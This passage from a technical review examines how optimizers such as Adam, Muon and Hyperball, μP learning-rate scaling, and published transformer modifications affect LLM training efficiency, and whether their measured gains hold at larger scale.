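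Each gradient comes from one batch of text, so it is noisy. Momentum averages out some of the noise and speeds up movement in directions where successive gradients agree. Adam also divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient. The hats correct for the averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If one weight's gradient stays at 5 and another's stays at 0.005, Adam moves both by $\eta$ per step, while gradient descent moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. AdamW adds weight decay, which subtracts $\eta\lambda w_t$ from each weight at each step to limit its growth.

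### Adam's success came before the explanation

Kingma and Ba introduced Adam in 2014, and it became the default optimizer for language models long before anyone could explain why it beat gradient descent by so much on text. In 2024, Kunstner and colleagues proposed that rare tokens are the main reason. Suppose some weights matter only for predicting one token. If that token is one in every 20, the weights' average gradient over a large batch might be 0.05. If it is one in a million, the average might be 0.000001. Gradient descent would then move the common token's weights 50,000 times as fast as the rare token's, while Adam would move both at about the same speed.

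Kunstner and colleagues found that gradient descent reduced the loss on rare tokens much more slowly than on common ones, and that this gap was smaller with Adam. They produced the same pattern in image classifiers and even linear models by training them on data with similarly unequal class frequencies. This is good evidence that the pattern depends on frequency rather than on something peculiar to transformers.

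Researchers still disagree about the details. According to *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), Pan and Li (2023) attribute Adam's advantage to steps in directions where the loss curves less sharply. *Signal Frequency Imbalance and Ill-Conditioning* extends the rare-token account to any signal that appears in only a small part of the data. In its simplified problem, rarity slows gradient descent only when batches are large, because averaging over a large batch dilutes rare signals.

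Adam built on a deliberate idea rather than a lucky accident. Its ancestor AdaGrad, from 2011, gave larger steps to weights for rare features by design. The general idea therefore came before Adam's success, but the evidence that it explains that success in language models came about ten years after Adam. The gain may not depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam was less than twice as efficient as gradient descent and that the gain was about the same at every model size they tested, but they tested only very small models.

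### Predicting the learning rate from width

Maximal update parametrization (μP), the rule Simon and colleagues describe for adjusting learning rates to a network's width, is arguably a better example of theory that led practice.

The main step of the derivation starts with a layer that has $n$ inputs, each of size about 1. Its starting weights are random, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$. Each output adds up $n$ terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its size is about $\sqrt n\cdot 1/\sqrt n=1$ at any width.

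Updates don't cancel in this way. The gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is $\delta_ix_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the gradient at that output. Early in training, Adam changes the weight by about $-\eta\,\text{sign}(\delta_ix_j)$. On the same input, the output therefore changes by

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}-\eta\,\text{sign}(\delta_ix_j)\,x_j=-\eta\,\text{sign}(\delta_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j|\approx-\eta n\,\text{sign}(\delta_i).$$

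Every term changes the output in the same direction, so the total change grows with the width $n$. With $\eta=0.004$, one step changes the output by about 1 at width 256 but by 16 at width 4,096, which is far too much for a layer whose outputs are of size 1. Making $\eta$ proportional to $1/n$ keeps the change the same at both widths, so the wider layer should use 0.00025.

Greg Yang and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had tuned a 40-million-parameter model, used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter one, and beaten the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model, and no one had to examine what a trained network had learned.

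The theory has a practical rival, however, which is to measure the best settings on small models and extrapolate. Wen and colleagues fitted a curve for each sensitive setting $h$ as a function of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$,

$$h(N,D)=\alpha N^{-A}D^{-B}+\beta ,$$

using 12 combinations of size and data. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings came within 0.003 nats of the best ones in a full search. They describe such curves as common practice for large models. μP needs fewer trial runs, but it has no monopoly on finding a good learning rate.

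### Muon evens out the directions of an update

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers, while Muon uses its matrix structure. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) inspected the updates that momentum and Adam produced for transformers and found that a few directions dominated them. They speculated that the weak directions are rare but still important for learning.

Any matrix can be written as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$. The matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular input directions (the columns of $V$) by a singular value (the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$) and sends the results along perpendicular output directions (the columns of $U$). Muon replaces the momentum matrix with $UV^\top$, which keeps the directions and sets every singular value to 1.

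Here is an update with singular values 10 and 0.1:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}5.05&4.95\\4.95&5.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

It multiplies the input (1, 1) by 10 and the input (1, −1) by 0.1, so it changes the layer's response to what its two inputs have in common far more than its response to the difference between them.

| Rule | Update matrix (rows) | Factor for (1, 1) | Factor for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
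| Momentum | (5.05, 4.95), (4.95, 5.05) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Adam's first step | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam does worse than plain momentum here because all four entries are about the same size, and dividing each by its own size removes the small differences that made up the weak direction. If the strong and weak directions had belonged to separate weights, with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Adam would have evened them out just as Muon does. This may be why Adam works well for rare tokens in the embedding table, where each token has its own row, while Muon helps in the inner layers, where each feature is spread across many weights. *Signal Frequency Imbalance and Ill-Conditioning* reports that gradients in those layers form clusters with recognizable meanings, which is consistent with this explanation.

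Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow. Muon instead divides $M$ by its overall size and repeats

$$X\leftarrow aX+b\,(XX^\top)X+c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

five times, with $a=3.4445$, $b=-4.7750$ and $c=2.0315$. Each singular value $s$ then changes to $as+bs^3+cs^5$ and the directions stay the same. For the matrix above:

| Iteration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
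| Weak direction | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

The values don't settle at exactly 1, but Jordan and colleagues found that anything from about 0.7 to 1.3 does no harm.

Muon came partly from looking at updates, but also from earlier theory and from trial and error. If Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, keeps no record of past gradients, its formula reduces to $UV^\top$. Theorists had pointed this out earlier in 2024, and had also suggested the fast iteration. Jordan and colleagues settled other choices by trial, such as leaving the embeddings and the output layer to AdamW. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* compares Muon with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates. The singular values of SOAP's updates spread over a factor of 2 to 3, while those of Muon's hardly spread at all. Yet the paper's experiments suggest that evening out the directions accurately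 isn't the whole reason for good performance.

Muon is also connected to μP. An update whose singular values are all 1 can't stretch any input, so the change in the layer's output doesn't grow with width as it does under Adam. Jordan and colleagues therefore say the learning rate shouldn't need retuning as the model grows.

### Muon needed repairs at scale

Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models and datasets grew (*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). The weights and the layers' outputs kept growing until they exceeded the range that a common 16-bit format represents precisely. Adding AdamW's weight decay to the small-scale recipe fixed this. In an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon without weight decay learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished ahead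 of both AdamW and the version without it.

The second repair changed the size of the updates. An $A\times B$ matrix with all singular values equal to 1 has entries of typical size $1/\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, so Muon moves the weights of a large matrix less than those of a small one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix the typical entry is 0.016, while AdamW's is 0.2 to 0.4. Liu and colleagues multiply Muon's update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, which lets engineers reuse a learning rate tuned for AdamW. But the scaled update breaks the width rule above. In a square layer twice as wide, the same learning rate stretches inputs $\sqrt2$ times as much, so engineers have to retune it or scale it down.

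Liu and colleagues estimate that Muon with both repairs needs about 52% of AdamW's compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. They used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters (3 billion active per token), on 5.7 trillion tokens.

A different problem appeared on the way to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a model with a trillion parameters. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest attention scores soon passed 1,000. This is the failure that QK-Norm prevents, and it happened more often with Muon than with AdamW. K2 uses latent attention, which doesn't build full keys when it generates text, so the team ruled out QK-Norm. They wrote a rule called QK-Clip. After each update, for every head whose largest score $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau=100$, it rescales the query and key matrices:

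$$\gamma=\frac{\tau}{S},\qquad W_q\leftarrow\sqrt\gamma\,W_q,\qquad W_k\leftarrow\sqrt\gamma\,W_k .$$

If a head's largest score is 400, then $\gamma=0.25$. Both matrices shrink by half and the score drops to 100. The team applied the rule head by head because only a few heads had exploding scores. (The part of the key that carries position is common to all heads, so the rule leaves it alone and shrinks the matching part of the query by the full $\gamma$.)

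K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Scores reached the cap of 100 early and drifted below it after about 30% of training, so the clipping was needed only for part of the run. This fits the view that understanding removes obstacles, since Kimi Team found the fault by measuring something inside the network and removed it with a rule that uses no knowledge of language.

### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

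Suppose that a well-tuned AdamW needs compute $C$ to reach some loss, and a new optimizer needs $C/1.1$. If researchers compare the new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW that needs $2C$, they will measure a gain of

$$\frac{2C}{C/1.1}=2.2 .$$

The measured gain is the true gain multiplied by how many times more efficient the baseline could be. If the baseline is half as efficient as it could be, an optimizer with no advantage would seem twice as good.

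A poorly tuned baseline can realistically account for a twofold speedup. Wen and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a recipe, based on GPT-3's, that many optimizer papers had used as their AdamW baseline. That speedup was larger than the one from any new optimizer they tested. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports a similar problem with LAMB, a 2019 optimizer that was supposed to beat Adam at very large batch sizes. With batches of 32,768 examples, a better-tuned Adam reached a pretraining loss of 1.277, compared with LAMB's 1.342.

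Comparing two optimizers with the same settings can be unfair, because the best settings for each may differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for one of the optimizers Wen and colleagues tested and 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing losses partway through training can also mislead, because the loss curves may cross when the learning rate falls at the end.

Jordan and colleagues favour public speed contests as a remedy, because the baseline is the previous record, which its holder had every reason to tune. If AdamW were faster, anyone could take the record back by returning to it. Muon improved the record for training a small language model by 35%, and the seven researchers who set the next 12 records all used it. This is fairly convincing evidence that Muon trains small models faster than AdamW.

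### What fair tuning found

Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimizers separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They trained models of four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Optimizers that work on whole matrices, such as Muon and SOAP, consistently beat those that treat each weight separately, at least in the smaller models. But no gain exceeded 1.4, and the gains from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 at the largest size. At that size, with the most data, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 67.0%.

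At the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training budgets, a 1.4-fold gain is worth about three months of growth and a 1.1-fold gain about 25 days. These figures may be too high, because Wen and colleagues measured the gains in tokens and estimated up to 10% extra work per step. Jordan and colleagues estimate that Muon adds well under 1%, even for a model with 405 billion parameters. *Dion* (2025) objects that this estimate assumes no two chips repeat the same work, although the existing distributed version of Muon can't avoid such repetition.

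A curve fitted to 16 of their runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, but this is a long extrapolation from small differences. Their results also show that, at a fixed model size, the gain from matrix optimizers grew with the amount of data, and developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Kimi K2, for example, was trained on nearly 500 tokens per active parameter.

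The two trends make a single curve against compute hard to interpret. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) criticizes such fits because they combine model size and data into one number. Liu and colleagues' twofold gain comes from a comparison of this kind, made at one ratio of data to parameters. Wen and colleagues also criticize that comparison for reusing settings across optimizers. But those settings had been tuned for AdamW, so reusing them should have hurt Muon, if anything. A weak baseline therefore isn't an obvious explanation for the gap between 1.9 and 1.1.

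Another benchmark, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), ranks two refinements of Adam above Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size is the main reason. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while their own runs used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favours methods that reduce noise.

### Can the gain be restored?

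Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, suspected that weight decay was part of the problem. In a network with normalization layers, doubling a weight matrix often doesn't change the output, because the next normalization cancels the doubling. In those cases only the matrix's direction matters, so it isn't obvious why weight decay, which shrinks the weights, should help.

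Let $R$ be the overall length of the weight matrix (the root of the sum of its squared entries) and $U$ the length of each update. If updates point in random directions, then

$$R_{t+1}^2\approx(1-2\eta\lambda)R_t^2+\eta^2U^2 .$$

The length stops changing when decay balances growth, at $R^2=\eta U^2/2\lambda$. Each step then turns the matrix through an angle of about

$$\frac{\eta U}{R}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

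Weight decay indirectly controls how fast the weight matrix turns. With a learning rate of $\eta=0.004$ and weight decay of $\lambda=0.1$, the rotation settles at about 1.6 degrees per step. The Hyperball method controls this angle directly by fixing the length of the weights and of the updates. It can be added to Adam, Muon or another optimizer.

| Comparison with AdamW | Parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|
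| Muon, Liu and colleagues | Fitted across sizes | 1.9 |
| Best matrix optimizers, Wen and colleagues (2025) | 0.1B | 1.4 |
| Muon, Wen and colleagues (2025) | 1.2B | 1.1 |
| Muon with Hyperball, Wen and colleagues (2026) | 1.2B | 1.2–1.3 |

The gain with Hyperball also grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 nats lower than AdamW's, although the researchers had chosen the settings for both by hand. The earlier curve had plain Muon losing under similar conditions. Hyperball also improves Adam, so some of the gain comes from Hyperball itself.

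Hyperball also makes the best learning rate more stable as depth changes. Across models with 4 to 512 layers, it varied about fourfold with ordinary Muon and threefold with AdamW, but only 1.4-fold with Hyperball. In theory, Muon's best learning rate stays constant as width changes, but this did not extend to depth.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) similarly reports that the gains hold across model sizes if μP-style rules set the learning rate. Together, these results suggest that at least some of the shrinkage came from carrying over settings that were wrong for larger models, not from a limit on what Muon can do.

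### Results from larger models in 2026

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports one of the largest direct comparisons, using a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, trained on a trillion tokens. The Muon run used batches twice as large as AdamW's and reached a lower loss with no spikes. AdamW became unstable as batches grew. Larger batches let more chips work at once, so being able to use them shortens training even when it doesn't reduce the total computation.

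Other developers have followed Moonshot in using Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among models trained with it. Notes on *Kimi K3* describe a version that treats each attention head separately. Adoption shows that Muon works at that scale, but not how much it saves, because nobody repeats a trillion-parameter run with AdamW for comparison.

Measurements during training have also helped to set up these large runs. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked the singular values of Muon's momentum in models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Muon uses repeated iterations to bring these values close to 1, and very small values need more iterations. The values shrink as models grow, but in most layers they shrink slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of model size. The standard five iterations should therefore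 stay accurate enough for most layers in much larger models, though the deepest layers may need more.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, AdamW models outperform Muon models after fine-tuning, which developers do before release. Larger models needed fewer tokens per parameter for this to happen. Li and colleagues argue that a model better withstands the disturbance fine-tuning causes to its outputs when the gap between the correct token's score and the wrong tokens' scores is large relative to the spread of the wrong scores. Muon did better on this measure with little pretraining data, and AdamW did better with a lot. If the pattern holds in the largest models, pretraining loss is the wrong thing to compare, and much of the evidence above overstates Muon's value to developers.

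*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) argues that Muon is usually fast only early in training. Its steps don't get smaller near a good solution unless the learning rate falls, so it overshoots, and the paper suggests switching to AdamW near the end of training. This is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' finding, in both papers, that the gain grows with longer training. *Normalize-Then-Precondition* (Gong, Teng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a variant that first gives every row of the update the same length, then evens out the update's directions. It beat both Muon and AdamW, but only in models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and early leads at that scale have already proved a poor guide to later results.

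### Theory of training or analysis of trained networks?

These cases mostly support the theory of training, which describes how weights, outputs and gradients change from step to step. μP and the analysis behind Hyperball are calculations of this kind, and both treat the data as little more than noise. Researchers also analyze what trained networks compute, as Barbero and colleagues did when they examined Gemma's slow rotations, but no optimizer described here depended on knowing what any neuron, head or feature was for.

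Muon's inspection of updates and Kimi Team's attention scores fall between the two. Both measure something inside a network, but they measure its state during training and are simple enough for any engineer to log. Potts would count them as interpretability. They are still poor evidence for reverse-engineering circuits, because printing a matrix's size would have revealed that it was growing too fast at least as soon as reverse-engineering would.

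Some explanations of optimizer gains depend on the data. Adam beats gradient descent by an unusually wide margin on text because a few words are very common and most are rare. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End* (2025) proposes that Muon also benefits from this imbalance, by learning rare facts faster. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) derives a better scaling exponent for Muon on such data, which would make its advantage grow with compute. The fairly tuned comparisons haven't shown this growth yet.

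## Do gains from transformer changes hold at larger scale?

Most published changes to the transformer don't improve it when other researchers test them. The few that help seem to keep their gains as models grow, but the gains are small. Most of the efficiency gained at large scale seems to come from two bigger changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

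### Most changes failed outside their own papers

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 40 published changes, all rebuilt in one codebase, with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters. The researchers used the same training settings for every model and tried to match either parameter count or computation. They tested the models on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. Most changes gave no meaningful improvement.

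Some of the changes that helped were minor, such as SwiGLU, which lowered the pretraining loss from 1.838 to 1.789, and RMSNorm, which lowered it to 1.821. Others added parameters or slowed the model down. The rest mostly came from people who had worked in the same codebase, which suggests that a gain can depend on details of the implementation.

Coding mistakes could also have caused the failures, so Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. All six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. To test whether poor tuning was to blame, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the standard transformer at the same point in training. This is reasonable evidence against poor tuning as the explanation for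 the Universal Transformer, but little evidence about the other techniques.

### Rankings changed with size

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, made a similar comparison at several sizes, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. These are some of the pretraining losses:

| Transformer's parameters | Transformer | With gated feed-forward layers | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
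|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16M | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| 60M | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| 223M | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 2.23 |
| 738M | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| 2.9B | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.55 | |

The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, was slightly ahead of the plain transformer at the smallest size but clearly behind it at the largest. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute. Its loss fell by only 0.07 between 223 and 738 million parameters, half as much as the transformer's. The plain transformer improved fastest with compute of all the architectures, although it wasn't the best at every size.

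The gated layers' advantage disappeared at 2.9 billion parameters. This is limited evidence that the gain shrinks with scale, because the smallest gated model had 26 million parameters, not 16 million, and the result at the largest size depends on one pair of runs.

Tay and colleagues also found that a lower loss didn't always mean better performance on tasks. When they enlarged MLP-Mixer, which mixes tokens without attention, from 233 to 739 million parameters, its loss fell from 1.90 to 1.73. But its score on the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE fell from 58.1 to 47.8.

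### A stricter test at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Tencent ran a similar test of 19 mostly newer changes (their count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline) in a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each version on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. They mainly compared average accuracy on 12 tasks, such as commonsense questions and reading comprehension.

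Two runs of the same model can score differently by chance. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the baseline three times and got 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They also had to allow for the number of tests. If none of the 19 changes had any effect and each had a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false success would be

$$1-0.95^{19}\approx 0.62 .$$

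They used the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold for each change to $0.05/19\approx0.0026$. The table shows each version's difference from the baseline, which averaged 48.29 at 1.2 billion parameters and scored 49.89 in a single run at 3 billion.

| Modification | What it does | 1.2B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Lets attention weights be exactly zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
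| HybridNorm | Pre-norm for attention, post-norm for feed-forward layers | +0.67 | Diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each layer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | Uses a feed-forward function without a gate | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Lets some heads mask tokens for others | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds a different gated function to QK-Norm | +0.34 | +1.69 |
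| Output gate + QK-Norm | Adds one gate per head to QK-Norm | +0.26 | |
| Softmax cap | Limits attention scores to ±50 | +0.25 | |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| Value Residual | Reuses the first layer's values | +0.17 | |
| GeGLU | Changes the function in the gate | +0.05 | |
| DenseFormer | Averages the outputs of earlier layers | −0.20 | |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one softmax from another | −0.50 | |
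| LayerScale | Scales each layer's output, starting near zero | −0.91 | |
| Hyper-connections | Adds a second residual stream | −2.03 | Diverged |
| Attention residuals | Uses attention to combine earlier layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Sharpens the softmax according to text length | −6.21 | Diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Weights each token independently | −16.12 | −18.03 |

Only Softpick and HybridNorm beat the baseline after correction. These two results are less certain than they look, because the noise estimate comes from just three runs. HybridNorm had one run at this size. Softpick had three, and comparing them with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, which would be convincing in a single test but misses the threshold for 19 tests. The function Zhao and colleagues call Softpick also differs from the original Softpick.

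HybridNorm failed to train at 3 billion parameters. All three attempts diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500, soon after the learning rate peaked. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to the post-norm half of the design, since post-norm is known to be unstable in deep networks.

The seven other promising versions all finished and beat the baseline, by 0.93 to 1.69 points. Among these seven, Softpick fell from first to sixth, and QK-Norm with GeGLU moved into first. All seven were compared with the same baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, every gain is inflated. Random variation would have to be much larger than at 1.2 billion parameters to explain the whole improvement, so these results are better evidence that the changes help than of how much they help.

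These results give some support to design based on understanding. QK-Norm and Softpick address faults that researchers had observed inside networks, and both helped at both sizes. But QK-Norm scored lower when combined with an output gate, which also reduces attention sinks. ReLU², which came from Primer's automated search, did nearly as well as QK-Norm at the smaller size. QK-Norm's larger gain at 3 billion parameters also conflicts with Tao and colleagues' finding that QK-Norm did not change the loss at 1 billion and slightly raised it at 7 billion.

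We can convert these scores very roughly into compute. Going from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters took about 2.5 times as much compute and raised the baseline's score by 1.6 points. At that rate, Softpick's gain at the smaller size is equivalent to using $2.5^{0.93/1.6}\approx1.7$ times as much compute, and QK-Norm's is equivalent to using about 1.4 times as much. Both figures are probably too high, because the larger baseline was trained on only about eight tokens per parameter, which is an inefficient use of compute.

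### Why did sigmoid attention do so badly?

Sigmoid attention's validation loss was 2.547, only 2.4% above the baseline's 2.489, yet it scored 16 points lower on the tasks. SSMax's loss was 3.0% above the baseline's, and it scored 6 points lower. Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers who change attention should test it on tasks as well as measure loss. The advice is sensible, but the size of these two gaps may come from how the methods were set up.

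For a score $s$, the weight in their version of sigmoid attention is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the text. No token's weight can exceed $1/1{,}024$ in a text of 1,024 tokens, so a head can't focus on one word. This fits the worst failure. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero. A sigmoid without the division by $n$, like the one in the experiment on attention sinks described earlier, has no such limit.

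Text length may also have hurt the benchmark scores. Training and validation used sequences of 1,024 tokens, but benchmark questions are usually shorter. If the code uses each question's actual length $n$, sigmoid attention's weights in a 100-token question would be about ten times as large as in training. SSMax's formula also contains $n$. Attention residuals don't depend on it, and their poor scores matched their poor loss. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but sigmoid attention's average score of 32% is suspiciously close to guessing for a model with a nearly normal loss.

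Their breakdown by task is also inconsistent with a 16-point drop in the average. They report that sigmoid attention lost 3 to 8 points on each task other than LAMBADA, which would lower the average by at most 11 points.

### Was the test fair to new methods?

Using the same settings for every model favours the baseline, because people tuned those settings for models like it. The best learning rate usually falls as networks get wider, yet Zhao and colleagues used the same rate at both sizes. A lower rate might have kept HybridNorm from failing. LayerScale begins by multiplying each layer's output by 0.0001, so it may have needed more training.

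Zhao and colleagues kept the settings fixed because uneven tuning can create false gains. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change shouldn't depend much on the settings. That standard is reasonable for an engineer choosing a reliable component, but too strict for judging whether an idea is good. Wen and colleagues' optimizer study tuned each method separately, which is fairer but takes much more compute.

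Training on 23 billion tokens may also be too little to show real benefits. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers showed no clear gain in ordinary language models after 100 billion tokens, but they helped after a trillion tokens of better data. Zhao and colleagues also tested hyper-connections only in a simplified form, without the part that mixes the streams before each layer.

They also chose the 19 changes to cover several parts of the transformer, and required each to have published results at half a billion parameters or more. Two successes out of 19 is therefore not an estimate of how often published changes work.

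### Small changes gave small, steady gains

Gundlach and colleagues measured compute-equivalent gains directly. They started from a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, reverted one part at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. These figures come from the revised version of their paper, first released in November 2025.

| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
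|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm after each layer | RMSNorm before each layer | 1.87 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Sine and cosine positions | RoPE | 1.44 |
| GeLU feed-forward function | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm before each layer | RMSNorm before each layer | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Below 1.05 |
| Adam | AdamW | About 1 |

No gain reached a factor of 2. Other estimates for RoPE are similar. Gundlach and colleagues cite 1.1 to 1.3 from EleutherAI and 1.7 from Sanderson and colleagues (2025), who also found 1.7 for layer normalization. RoPE may help more in practice, because these experiments used texts of only 128 tokens.

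The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that combined the older normalization, positional encoding, feed-forward function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured factor was 1.33 using fitted curves and 2.7 using individual training runs. By the fitted curves, reverting all four parts did less harm than moving RMSNorm alone, possibly because an older part works badly among newer ones.

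The overlap is also what the obstacle view would predict. If two changes remove the same obstacle, the second has little left to fix.

To see whether the gain depended on scale, they trained the retro and modern transformers at sizes from 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The part of the loss above its floor fell as $C^{-0.089}$ for the retro version and $C^{-0.093}$ for the modern one. They treat these exponents as practically the same. Taken literally, the difference would make the modern version's gain grow as $C^{0.04}$, slightly more than doubling over a 100-million-fold increase in compute. That would be useful, but far smaller than the growth in compute.

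### Two changes whose gains grew with compute

The LSTM behaved differently, with an exponent of only 0.067. To keep up with a modern transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM needs compute proportional to

$$C^{0.093/0.067}\approx C^{1.39}.$$

The transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM therefore grows with the transformer's compute $C$ as about $C^{0.39}$, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

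The second change concerns how to divide a training budget. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, so a larger model has to see less text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that models and data should grow at more similar rates, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly. They summarized the trade-off as

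$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} .$$

The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks with more data. Here is how the two rules spend $10^{23}$ operations:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 222 billion | 75 billion | 2.12 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.00 |

The first rule reduces the size term to 0.06 but leaves the data term at 0.37, so it puts too much compute into size. Matching the second rule's efficiency would save a factor of about 7 in compute at this budget, but only 1.2 at $10^{20}$ operations. The small saving at lower budgets may be why the mistake lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive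 runs.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, their figure for training budgets in 2023. Moving from the LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule gives a gain of 352, and rebalancing gives another 3.7. Everything they treat as constant gives 2.6. That includes a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward networks for each token. The total is about 3,360. Because gains multiply, they compare logarithms, and the two changes that depend on scale account for

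$$\frac{\ln 1{,}309}{\ln 3{,}360}\approx 88\% .$$

### How far can the extrapolation be trusted?

Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of historical language models and estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues' total is within a factor of 6.5 of that estimate. At small scale, they could account for a factor of only about 76, even after adding rough estimates for better data and tokenizers. Gains that grow with compute would explain much of the difference between 76 and 22,000.

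But this agreement is weak confirmation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the earlier estimate, acknowledges that the estimate assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Correcting this could lower the estimated rate of yearly progress by as much as a factor of nine. The essay also criticizes Gundlach and colleagues for extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and calls for repeating the experiment at larger scale.

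The total is very sensitive to the exponents. If the gap between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at $10^{16}$ operations held fixed, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers. Still, the two changes accounted for most of the gain in all of these calculations.

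Some of the supposedly constant gains may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one that found a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$. In both, the gain grew with compute. The growth rates differ, but both results suggest that a constant factor of 2 is too low.

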